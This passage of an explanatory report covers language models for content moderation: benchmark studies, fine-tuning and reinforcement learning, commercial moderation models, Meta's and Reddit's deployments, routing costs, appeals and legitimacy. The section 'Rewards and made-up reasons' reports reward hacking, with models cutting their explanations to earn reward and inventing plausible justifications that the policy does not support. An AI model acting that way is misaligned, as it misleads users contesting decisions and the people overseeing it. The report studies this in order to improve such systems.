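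They tested HIPPO on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets, using examples it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they tuned a separate model on each dataset, prompted GPT-5-mini, and looked up the best published result for each task. The table shows the averages and the results for the five most basic tasks, which involve deciding whether a post is abusive at all. Scores are macro F1, except on a few of the other tasks.

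| Task | HIPPO | Separately tuned | GPT-5-mini | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI18) | 81.0 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 83.7 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 88.4 |
| Hateful or offensive posts (HASOC19) | 76.7 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 79.5 |
| Hate against women and immigrants (HatEval19) | 56.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 70.8 |
| Offensive posts (OffensEval20) | 92.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Average of these five | 78.2 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 80.3 |
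| Average of all 17 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 68.5 |

Training on everything together helped, since HIPPO beat the separately tuned models on 14 of the 17 tasks. It also had a higher average than the best published systems, but it won only seven of the 17 comparisons with them. Its higher average depends on one task, sorting misogynistic tweets into finer categories, where it scored 73.4 against 42.9. Without that task, the two averages are nearly equal. Still, many of the published systems combine several models built for a single dataset, while HIPPO is one small model.

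HIPPO's 15-point lead over GPT-5-mini shrinks to less than four points on the five basic questions. GPT-5-mini did much worse on tasks with their own categories or answer formats, such as marking the exact words that annotators had found toxic (25.9 against HIPPO's 64.3). The prompts contained no definitions or annotation guidelines, so they gave GPT-5-mini little information about how annotators had applied the labels in a particular dataset, which HIPPO had learned from thousands of examples.

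HIPPO did worst relative to the alternatives on HatEval's tweets about women and immigrants. It scored 14 points below the best published system and slightly below the 58.1 that the same Qwen model scored before tuning. Tuning also lowered scores on two tasks where the model must decide whether an insult has a target.

### Posts from an unfamiliar source

A platform's posts and rules won't match any of the 36 datasets exactly. To test HIPPO on unfamiliar data, Edman and colleagues trained nine more versions, each without one of the test datasets. These versions averaged 56.4 on the omitted datasets, compared with 50.4 for the untuned model and 70.3 for the full HIPPO. Less than a third of the improvement therefore carried over to datasets left out of training.

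On the five basic questions, more of the gain from tuning carried over. The average was 67.4 before tuning, 73.2 after tuning with the dataset left out of training, and 78.2 with it included. But GPT-5-mini averaged 74.6 on these questions without any moderation training. For a platform without its own labels, a small model tuned on other people's datasets may be cheaper than a large prompted one, but these results give little reason to expect it to be more accurate.

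English training made HIPPO worse in other languages, where it scored below the untuned model on ordinary classification tasks and multilingual HateCheck sentences. Its HateCheck results were weakest in Arabic and Hindi. It was nearly perfect on non-hateful sentences in every language but poor on slurs, so it was probably missing hate rather than flagging too much. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally did better than the untuned model on HateCheck and about as well on classification. A developer with only English labels may therefore do better to stop training early.

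Model size mattered most among the smallest models. A version with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no" when asked to. Going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the average only from 70.3 to 71.7, while training time on one high-end chip rose from about one day to four. Similar-sized models from Meta and Microsoft averaged 69.5 and 67.2 after the same training, so the choice of base model made a modest difference.

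### Tuning a model for one community

A forum with years of moderation decisions can use them to train a model. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 15 large Reddit communities, using removals from 2016 and 2017. They tuned small open models on 8,000 comments from each community, half of which moderators had removed. They compared these models with larger ones, including GPT-4o, that received only the rules, the comment and the comment before it.

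The best small model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, matched moderators' decisions 78% of the time, while GPT-4o matched them 66% of the time. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy and recall. They assume that 5% of comments break the rules, which is close to an estimate Zhan and colleagues cite for the share of Reddit comments that are antisocial.

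| | Mistral NeMo, tuned | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, half of comments removed | 78% | 66% |
| Recall | 78% | 45% |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 22% | 13% |
| Precision at 5% violations | 16% | 15% |

Tuning mainly helped the small model catch more violations. In 1,000 comments with 50 violations, the tuned model would catch about 39 and GPT-4o about 22. But the tuned model would also flag about 209 acceptable comments, compared with 124 for GPT-4o.

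Zhan and colleagues suggest using tuned models to find comments for human review and prompted models for automatic removal, because prompted models raise fewer false alarms. The calculation supports only the first suggestion. By the moderators' standard, about 85% of GPT-4o's removals would be wrong, as would about three quarters of those made by Command R+, the most precise model in the test. Some of these apparent errors would be violations that moderators had missed, but probably too few to justify automatic removal.

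Labelled examples in the prompt did not replace tuning. With two or four random examples, GPT-4o's accuracy rose or fell by less than four points in the five communities tested. The study doesn't show whether a large model would have done better still after tuning, or whether a BERT-type classifier trained on the same 8,000 comments would have matched the small language models.

The benefit also depended on the community. The tuned models averaged 91% accuracy on r/changemyview, where users debate opinions under detailed rules, but only 60% on r/AskReddit. Some of their mistakes on r/changemyview seemed to come from shortcuts. All three wrongly flagged ten acceptable comments that contained links, though each of these comments was judged correctly by at least one prompted model. They also tended to flag short comments, such as one that praised another user's point as succinct.

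A new community has no past decisions to train a model on, but it might borrow another community's model. On r/movies, models tuned on r/aww (cute animals) and r/nba reached 80% accuracy, slightly better than the best prompted model. On r/askscience, the best borrowed model reached 65%, and the average was only 58%. Similarity in size, description or rules rarely predicted which models would transfer well, so a community would need some labelled comments to choose one.

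### Learning from pairs of verdicts

Preference optimisation is less well tested for moderation. In a small study, *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, the online dictionary. Each sentence contains a term that may be hateful, and usually three people had judged whether the term was hateful in that context.

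The first task was to predict the majority's judgement. In each pair, the better answer gave the correct label and the worse answer gave the incorrect one. The second task was to predict how many annotators would call the term hateful. For the sentence "We think that people who cycle without a helmet are idiots", the better answer might be that all annotators would, and the worse answer that few would.

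Loftus and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one that had only been instruction-tuned and one that had also been through RLHF. The table shows macro F1 scores.

| Model | Majority label: before | after DPO | Share of annotators: before | after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| With RLHF | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.308 | 0.311 |

DPO clearly helped in only one case, the RLHF model's predictions of the majority label. That model was weak at recognising hateful uses before DPO, and even afterwards it did worse than the instruction-tuned model did with no extra training. The best BERT-based method from earlier work on the dataset was about as accurate as the better Llama model (78% against 76%).

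The gain of 0.003 is too small to support Loftus and colleagues' conclusion that DPO improves the RLHF model's predictions of disagreement. The training pairs may partly explain the small gain. To keep the contrast clear, they never paired "all" with "most", so the model got no direct practice in telling unanimous judgements from split ones. After DPO, the RLHF model's F1 was only 0.07 on sentences that every annotator had found hateful. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same labels with ordinary supervised tuning, so the study can't show whether the pairs themselves added anything.

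### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning has stronger results, though the evidence comes from companies' private data. Meta's researchers tested it on three policy-violation tasks from the company's products, mainly with Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred expert labels often did as well as one trained by supervised tuning on tens of thousands.

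Expert labels are slow to produce. According to the paper, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, training reviewers then takes a couple of months, and those reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

Meta's researchers reduced the number of labels further by choosing posts on which the model was inconsistent. They ran a model six times on each of 677 training examples and found 61 on which its verdicts differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set. This fits the formula for A, since the model learns nothing about the verdict from a post on which its answers are all right or all wrong. Finding inconsistent posts doesn't require labels, so a platform could run the model on unlabelled posts first and send experts only the ones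 that produce mixed verdicts.

Training this way needs fewer labels but more computing and carefully chosen settings. On one task, at the threshold where 90% of flags were correct, recall was 18% when each update used a batch of 128 and 81% with a batch of 1,024. A platform with only a few hundred labels might struggle to find good settings and still have enough examples left for a fair test.

Much of the benefit seems to have been greater consistency. On one task, reinforcement learning after supervised tuning raised the chance that a single answer was correct from 72% to 82%. The supervised model could already reach the right verdict on many of the posts it got wrong on a single try if it was given several tries, so the extra training mostly made it reach that verdict more reliably.

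### Rewards and made-up reasons

Rewarding only the final label had the side effect of shortening the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained almost nothing before the verdict. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. The explanations also appeared to contain fewer factual errors over time, but mainly because they contained fewer statements.

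Supervised tuning before reinforcement learning kept the explanations orderly, but it also made the model increasingly write plausible reasons to fit the label it predicted was right, even when the policy in the prompt didn't support them. An author who appealed against such a verdict would get a well-organised explanation that was wrong about the rules.

The researchers responded by adding rewards for correct format, suitable explanation length and sound reasoning to the one for accuracy. Another model or a person used a checklist to judge whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly. For Qwen3 8B on one task, the full set of rewards raised precision from 43% to 54% and recall from 58% to 71%, compared with rewarding accuracy and format alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and nearly half of the flags were still wrong.

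Supervised tuning can also target explanations. Di Bonaventura and colleagues trained Llama 2 on structured explanations and outside sources of knowledge, and their survey of experts found that its explanations matched human judgement better. This makes the explanations more plausible, but they don't necessarily reflect more faithfully how the model reached its decision.

Training didn't remove the overconfidence that comes with written reasoning. Meta's researchers reduced it by generating several separate lines of reasoning and averaging the resulting probabilities. If four lines of reasoning give probabilities of a violation of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, the average is 0.74, which marks the post as doubtful. Averaging four raised recall at 90% precision by about five points on one task, and averaging more added little.

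The paper identifies its three tasks only by number, and one seems to involve comparing profile pictures, so the results may not apply to toxic speech. OpenAI used a similar method to train an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, on its own policies, rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason from a policy to a verdict.

### How ready-made models take in a policy

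Most platforms won't train a model themselves, but they can use one that a developer has already trained for moderation. These models differ in how much of the policy a platform can change.

Mistral's moderation service has its rules built in, so a developer sends it only a text and gets back a score for each category. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists 11 categories, including hate and discrimination, violence and threats, and self-harm. The developer can ignore a category or change the score at which their platform acts, but can't redefine the category. The hate category covers only abuse based on protected characteristics such as race or religion. An ordinary insult to a stranger doesn't clearly belong in any of the 11.

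When Mistral AI changes its moderation categories, its customers have to adapt. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced the first version, which had nine categories. In *Mistral Moderation 2411*, the company now tells users to move to a replacement with new categories for dangerous content, criminal content and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules). Platforms that set their own thresholds may also have to recalibrate them whenever the underlying model changes.

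Llama Guard's prompt includes a list of categories. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a template with 14 hazards, from violent crimes to misuse of tools that run computer code. The hazards come from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates. A developer can substitute other categories, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* points to a template for doing so. But Meta trained Llama Guard on the standard list, so a platform that changes a definition should check that the verdicts change with it.

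OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a full written policy along with each post and reasons before answering. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this "bring-your-own-policy" and expects platforms to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. Platforms can inspect the reasoning, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

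The same report includes results for the original gpt-oss models, which show how much the extra training helped. Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 32.5% to 46.3% when it had to be right under several of OpenAI's policies at once. Its F1 on two public test sets rose by less than three points. The bigger gain may partly come from familiarity with how OpenAI writes policies, in which case a forum that writes its rules differently would benefit less.

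Mistral AI has since released a model that accepts a platform's own rules. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence against a protected group, and returns a score calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It is much cheaper to run than gpt-oss-safeguard because it writes no reasoning, but this also means that users whose posts are flagged have no explanation to contest.

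To stop Shieldstral from memorising a fixed set of rules, its developers wrote groups of easily confused policies. They then had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each new version broke one policy but not a similar one. A model that reacts only to unpleasant words can't tell such policies apart. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shieldstral* that a small model trained this way can match or beat much larger models with fixed categories.

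### Chatbot tests and social media posts

The evidence for that conclusion comes mostly from conversations with chatbots. The table shows some of the F1 scores in Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

| Chatbot test | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, users' requests | 88.1 | 87.3 | 74.3 |
| WildGuardTest, chatbots' replies | 80.4 | 80.7 | 66.8 |
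| ToxicChat, users' requests | 84.1 | 79.8 | 51.0 |
| PolyGuard, requests in several languages | 84.6 | 83.0 | 62.1 |

Moderating a chatbot differs from moderating a forum. A request for advice on hurting someone without getting caught is dangerous because the chatbot might help. On a forum, the main concern is often how a comment affects the people who read it, which can depend on their relationship and earlier posts. Llama Guard 4's developers built it for moderating chatbots, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes its purpose as filtering the inputs and outputs of applications based on language models.

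Where scores on social media posts exist, they are lower. Llama Guard 3, the previous version, did poorly on real comments in the PersonaHate study. AlDahoul and colleagues found general-purpose models more accurate, but their evidence is weaker because only part of their text data tests the detection of toxic posts. Their dataset of tweets about gender-based violence labels every tweet with a type of violence and includes no unrelated tweets, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Their Amazon reviews have no labels for abuse. Their best evidence on toxic speech therefore comes from the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues.

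HIPPO and the tuned Reddit models trained on posts and comments, so their results are a better guide for a forum, though less impressive than most of the chatbot scores.

### What the labels leave out

Training on thousands of labels can average out careless mistakes, but not contradictions between two sets of labeling rules. HatEval's annotators counted a tweet as targeted only if it was aimed at an individual, while HASOC's also counted groups. A tweet about immigrants could therefore be labeled targeted in HASOC but not in HatEval.

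HIPPO scored 80.0 on the HatEval task that includes this question, but 29.3 when Edman and colleagues left HatEval out of its training. The untuned model scored 33.3. HIPPO had probably learned to recognise HatEval's tweets and apply HatEval's rule to them, which wouldn't help with a new forum's posts.

Adding each dataset's definitions to the prompts might help, but Edman and colleagues point out that fixed wording could simply reveal which dataset an example comes from, so they suggest paraphrasing the definitions. Shieldstral's developers varied the wording of their instructions for a similar reason and also told the model how strict to be for each source.

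Some disagreements about toxicity can't be settled from the text alone. Kath and colleagues cite research in which "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" could be neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone of voice. They also describe a study in which annotators' psychological traits affected how many messages they labelled harmful. More training on the majority's labels would make a model better at predicting those labels but no more acceptable to people who disagree with them.

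Rules also change after training. Zhan and colleagues trained their models on decisions from 2016 and 2017, and they warn that such models may not suit a community's later norms, so a forum would have to keep collecting decisions and retraining. The forum would at least choose when its model changed. When Zhan and colleagues compared two 2024 releases of GPT-4o, the later one missed 2,166 rule-breaking comments that the earlier one had caught.

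Past moderators' mistakes are harder to deal with, because the model learns from them and researchers usually count agreement with them as success. Still, training sometimes corrects these mistakes. On r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and the rules forbid misusing it. The tuned models flagged some delta comments that moderators had left up. Zhan and colleagues reviewed these comments and judged the models correct, because moderators had removed nearly identical ones elsewhere in the data. The models had learned the moderators' usual decision and applied it more consistently than the moderators did.

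Training a model on moderators' decisions works only if the moderators are right most of the time. If they routinely ignore insults against one group, the model will learn to ignore them too, and copying that mistake will raise its accuracy score. A platform can check for such mistakes by having experienced moderators judge a sample of old posts again without seeing the original decisions. If they would overturn 20% of those decisions, a model that matches 95% of the originals must have copied at least three-quarters of the mistakes.

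## What has happened where platforms use them?

Meta has trained language models on its reviewers' past decisions and given the models much of the reviewers' work. Reddit has begun offering its volunteer moderators a model that enforces their communities' rules, and the moderators can choose how much it does. Most of the public evidence on how these systems perform comes from the companies or from skeptical employees and moderators.

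### Meta's move from people to models

For years Meta combined automated tools with reviewers from outside firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In May 2025 the company said it was relying more on AI to enforce its content policies, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2025). TechRound, citing Meta's integrity report for early 2025, says language models already outperformed human moderators in some policy areas. The models also removed posts from the human review queue when they classified them as harmless with high confidence.

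In March 2026, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that it would bring "more advanced AI systems" into content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg describes these tools as built on large language models. Meta gave several results from early tests:

- The systems found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
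- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

Meta's announcement gives no results for hate speech, bullying or harassment, and results on scams are a poor guide to those. One system recognised a fake shop from its real logo, unusually low prices and suspicious web address. An investigator could confirm that the site was fake, but no similar check can settle whether a joke about someone's religion is an attack. Meta also said the systems covered far more languages than the 80 or so it covered before, but gave no error rates for any of them.

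Meta promised to switch only after the new systems had consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta didn't say in the announcement whether a person would also handle an appeal over a single deleted comment.

The change seems to have happened sooner than "the next few years." In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta wanted models to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

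Summaries of that report give different dates for when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, while a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026 ("this year"). The later date is more likely, because Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Meta had only recently started testing the tools.

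The one-half figure covers only cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, so it excludes those that Meta's older classifiers already handled alone. The 90% target applies only to some types of content, but APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* omits this condition and describes a plan to replace 90% of Meta's content moderation.

Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. heise reports that the training data included reviewers' decisions on appeals. These are probably more reliable than first decisions because someone has looked at the post again, but they cover only posts where someone appealed.

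The Financial Times's sources said Meta would save billions of dollars a year and use the savings to help pay for its AI investments. Meta disputes this and says it is making the change to improve quality.

### Two accounts of the results

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess" (interviews summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said the models often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said users found it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and one employee had tried to contact teams that no longer existed.

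Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. Meta had given the same two figures to the Financial Times in June, so they may not cover the months the employees described. They may also be results for Gemini rather than Muse Spark.

The figures are also hard to interpret because they are relative, so they are consistent with very different error rates. Meta's statement doesn't make clear what "mistakes" means, but suppose it means wrongful removals, and that human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. The model would then remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, so about 8% of its removals would be mistakes. If the reviewers had been wrong about 400 of the 1,000, the model would remove 660 correctly and 348 wrongly, and about 35%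 of its removals would be mistakes.

An average can also hide poor results on toxic speech. If people made 1,000 mistakes, 900 on scams and 100 on hate speech, a model that made 20% fewer mistakes on scams and 50% more on hate speech would make 720 and 150. Its total of 870 would be 13% lower than the total for people. Nothing suggests that Meta's results look like this, but we can't rule it out from the published average.

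The result of a comparison also depends on which people the model was compared with and who decided that those people were wrong. Beating a contractor who spends 20 seconds on a post is easier than beating a policy specialist. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, mentions that Facebook has used a separate panel of three reviewers to check front-line decisions. A panel like that would make a reasonable standard if its members didn't know whether a person or a model had made each decision.

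Still, Meta is right to compare its models with people, because the models are replacing people. Human reviewers are often inconsistent, as Willner's test at Facebook showed, and a moderately accurate model may do better than tired people working quickly. If reviewers wrongly removed a million posts, a 13% reduction would spare 130,000 of them. The models may also help where the older classifiers were weak; The Decoder mentions satire and changing language.

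The employees' evidence is also limited. They can describe particular failures, but they are more likely to hear about wrongful removals than correct ones, so they can't easily tell whether mistakes have become more common. Some may also fear for their jobs. Both accounts could be true, because the models could make fewer mistakes than people while the loss of staff makes the remaining mistakes harder to fix.

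Meta could settle much of this by having specialists blindly judge random samples of decisions made by people and by models, in each language and policy area. It could publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately. Meta already publishes estimates of how much abuse users see. According to TechRound, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of viewed content on Facebook to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, after Meta changed its rules. Comparing these estimates before and after the switch would help show whether users now see more abuse, if Meta didn't change the rules at the same time.

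### Reddit lets moderators choose

Reddit's volunteer moderators have long used Automod, a program that looks mainly for words, phrases and patterns they specify. In August 2026 Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rule. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes Rules Hub as optional.

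Moderators write the rules, pick which ones the model enforces and decide what happens when it finds a violation. Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, gives the options as "send to queue, filter, or remove". In Automod, filtering hides a post until a moderator reviews it. The choice determines whether the model's errors mainly affect moderators or the people who post. If 20 of 100 flags are wrong, sending flagged posts to the queue gives moderators 20 posts to review unnecessarily, while automatic removal takes down 20 posts that broke no rule.

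Moderators can also test a rule on old posts before turning it on, and read logs showing why the model acted. Testing quickly exposes false alarms, but finding missed violations takes more work because someone has to read the posts the model didn't flag. Reddit has made Rules Hub available first to newly created communities, where testing is least useful because they have few old posts.

Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 of its over 100,000 communities. The company acknowledges that the tool isn't ready to replace existing ones in larger or more complicated communities. One moderator said it could enforce only two of their community's eight rules, according to the design company ZURB, and a Reddit vice-president conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing Automod. Reddit has promised not to change current enforcement until it has tested replacements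 with moderators, TNW (2026) reports.

This arrangement partly addresses Neumann and colleagues' worry that communities would lose control of their rules. A moderator who distrusts the model can stop it from removing posts or not use it at all, which a Facebook user can't do. But ordinary members don't have that choice, and a model may delete their posts without any person reading them, just as on Facebook. Reddit's approach also depends on volunteers having time to check what the model does, and those who most need help may have the least time.

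### Cost, delay and routing

Language models are slower and more expensive than toxicity classifiers. Kath and colleagues explain that a BERT-type classifier processes a whole post at once, while a language model generates its answer one token at a time. Huang cites research in which a language model took a few seconds per post and ordinary human moderators took 10 to 30 seconds. That delay could disrupt a live chat, but it hardly matters for a reported post that would otherwise wait in a queue.

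Huang argues that this makes language models a poor replacement for classifiers on easy posts, which classifiers already handle reasonably well. Meta, however, is using language models to replace human reviews, which cost more. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, 20 seconds of a reviewer's time costs about 5.6 cents, while the cheapest GPT-5.6 prompt in the Bluesky experiment cost about 0.4 cents per post.

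A platform can save more by routing, or sending each post to the cheapest moderator likely to judge it correctly. A small classifier clears most posts, a large language model checks the doubtful ones, and people decide the cases where the large model's confidence is low. Kath and colleagues recommend keeping large models for ambiguous cases such as sarcasm and complex harassment.

Suppose a platform gets 10 million posts a day, of which 0.29% are hateful, and a classifier places half of the hateful posts in the top 3.2% of scores. Both figures match the day of Twitter posts that Tonneau and colleagues studied. The classifier sends the top 3.2%, or 320,000 posts, to a large model and leaves the rest up. The large model decides 90% of the cases it receives and passes the other 10% to people. The table shows one possible outcome, and its last three rows are invented.

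| What happens to the post | Posts | Hateful posts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier leaves it up | 9,680,000 | 14,500 |
| Large model leaves it up | 280,000 | 1,500 |
| Large model removes it | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| A person decides | 32,000 | 5,800 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 29,000 |

At the GPT-5.6 rate, running the large model on every post would cost about $42,500 a day, compared with about $1,400 for 320,000 posts. At 20 seconds a post, people would need about 1,780 hours a day to read all 320,000, but about 180 to read the 32,000 that the model passes on.

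Even if people judged every post sent to them correctly, the platform would remove only 13,000 of the 29,000 hateful posts, or 45%. Most of the misses happen at the first stage, so a better language model would barely help. The platform could send more posts to the large model by lowering the classifier's threshold, but it would pay for more model calls and probably for more human reviews. Users could also report some of the missed posts.

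Routing depends on the large model recognising which posts are doubtful, but language models are often overconfident. Huang suggests having a person and a model judge the same post and treating disagreement as a sign of a hard case. Doing this for every post would save no human work, so Huang also proposes using the model only on posts that users have appealed or that a classifier has marked as uncertain. During an election or an ethnic conflict, a platform could lower the threshold for sending posts to human review.

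### Appeals and human review

In the example, the large model wrongly removes 800 posts a day, even though 90% of its removals are correct. No person looks at those posts unless the users who posted them appeal. Meta's support assistant, a chatbot released widely in March 2026, can help users find out why a post came down and how to appeal. The employees complain about what happens next, when a user needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

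The European Union's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post without human involvement. Article 17 requires the platform to give the post's author a specific explanation, including the facts it relied on, the law or rule the post broke, any use of automation in the decision, and the ways to challenge it. Under Article 20, all but small platforms must let users complain about a decision free of charge for at least six months after it is made. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated.

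Article 15 also requires yearly reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. This would provide some of the information missing from Meta's 13% figure. But the Act's text sets no formula for the error rate, and an average over all types of violation could still hide poor results on hate speech.

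Successful appeals can understate a platform's error rate because some authors give up or don't know that they can appeal. Suppose that a model removes 8,000 posts, 800 of them wrongly, and that 5% of the 800 affected authors appeal and win. The platform would restore 40 posts and calculate an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 10%. Checking a random sample of removals would avoid this problem because the sample would include posts whose authors never appealed.

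Human supervision may also do little if reviewers just approve what the model decided. TNW cites Wharton research in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time, though that figure doesn't show how many of those outputs were wrong. A platform could test for this by having some reviewers decide appeals without seeing the model's verdict. If they reversed far more removals than reviewers who did see it, the reviewers who saw it would be deferring too much to the model.

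Language models can also make appeals easier. Kath and colleagues describe a system in which the user explains the context of their post to a chatbot, which summarises it for a human reviewer. This could save time, but the summary might leave out the detail that makes the post acceptable, so the reviewer should also see the user's own words.

### Legitimacy beyond accuracy

Huang argues that researchers have focused too much on accuracy. People reasonably disagree about some posts, so not every case has a correct answer. Even judges with plenty of time disagree. Of the 43 free speech cases that Huang counts the US Supreme Court deciding over about 20 years, 26 had dissenting opinions. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would still be unfair if most of its mistakes harmed one minority.

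Huang proposes judging moderation by its legitimacy, that is, by whether users have good reason to accept a platform's power over what they post. In easy cases, legitimacy requires a platform to decide accurately and quickly, and to publish enough information for outsiders to see how its system works. Hard cases involve unclear facts, vague or conflicting rules, or a rule whose wording defeats its purpose. In these cases, Huang thinks a platform should justify its decision well and let the people affected take part, for example by commenting or appealing. On this view, language models are most useful for finding hard cases, drafting explanations, gathering context for reviewers and helping users respond.

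The argument depends partly on hard cases being rare. They probably are rare among all posts, most of which are plainly harmless, but they may be common among the posts that a toxicity filter flags. Annotators split three to two on 28% of the tweets that Lu and colleagues studied, and giving each of those the attention that Huang wants would be expensive. An explanation also has to give the real reason for a decision to make it more legitimate, and a model's explanation may not.

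*Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a 2025 report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reaches a similar view on where these models are useful. Its main author, Marlena Wisniak, discussed it with Hendrix (2025) in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*. Wisniak considers automated removal too risky because both wrongful removals and missed abuse would mostly affect marginalised groups. She sees more promise in using models to suggest a rewording before someone posts, explain removals and speed up appeals. GPT-5.1's later results on the full day of Twitter support her caution about hate speech, but the evidence on how models treat different groups is more mixed.

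Wisniak also worries that one developer's choices could spread to many platforms. If a model treats a political slogan as support for terrorism, every platform that uses the model may remove the slogan unless the platform corrects for this. Written policies reduce this risk only as far as the model follows them. Protests and crises pose another problem because the training data contains few examples of new slogans and events. Users also may not know whether to appeal to the platform or the model's developer. In the EU, the Digital Services Act largely settles this by making the platform responsible for handling complaints, whichever model it uses.

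In 2020, early in the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms were rapidly adopting should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By 2026, the EFF had accepted that it would not be temporary, as the title of its article *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) indicates.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has taken a more favourable view of the technology. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a response to the March announcement, its co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less harm to reviewers. But they warned that models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to audit the models' actual performance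 regularly and publish test results showing how they perform across cultures and conflict zones. The Board's earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, also called for continual testing focused on the users most at risk. The 13% and 10% figures fall well short of these requests because each is a single average for everyone.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board announced further research in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to write guidance for the whole industry. It asked the public for advice on routing, human review, appeals, audits and languages with little text online. The Board could help outsiders judge Meta's claims if Meta allows it to publish error rates for each language and type of violation.
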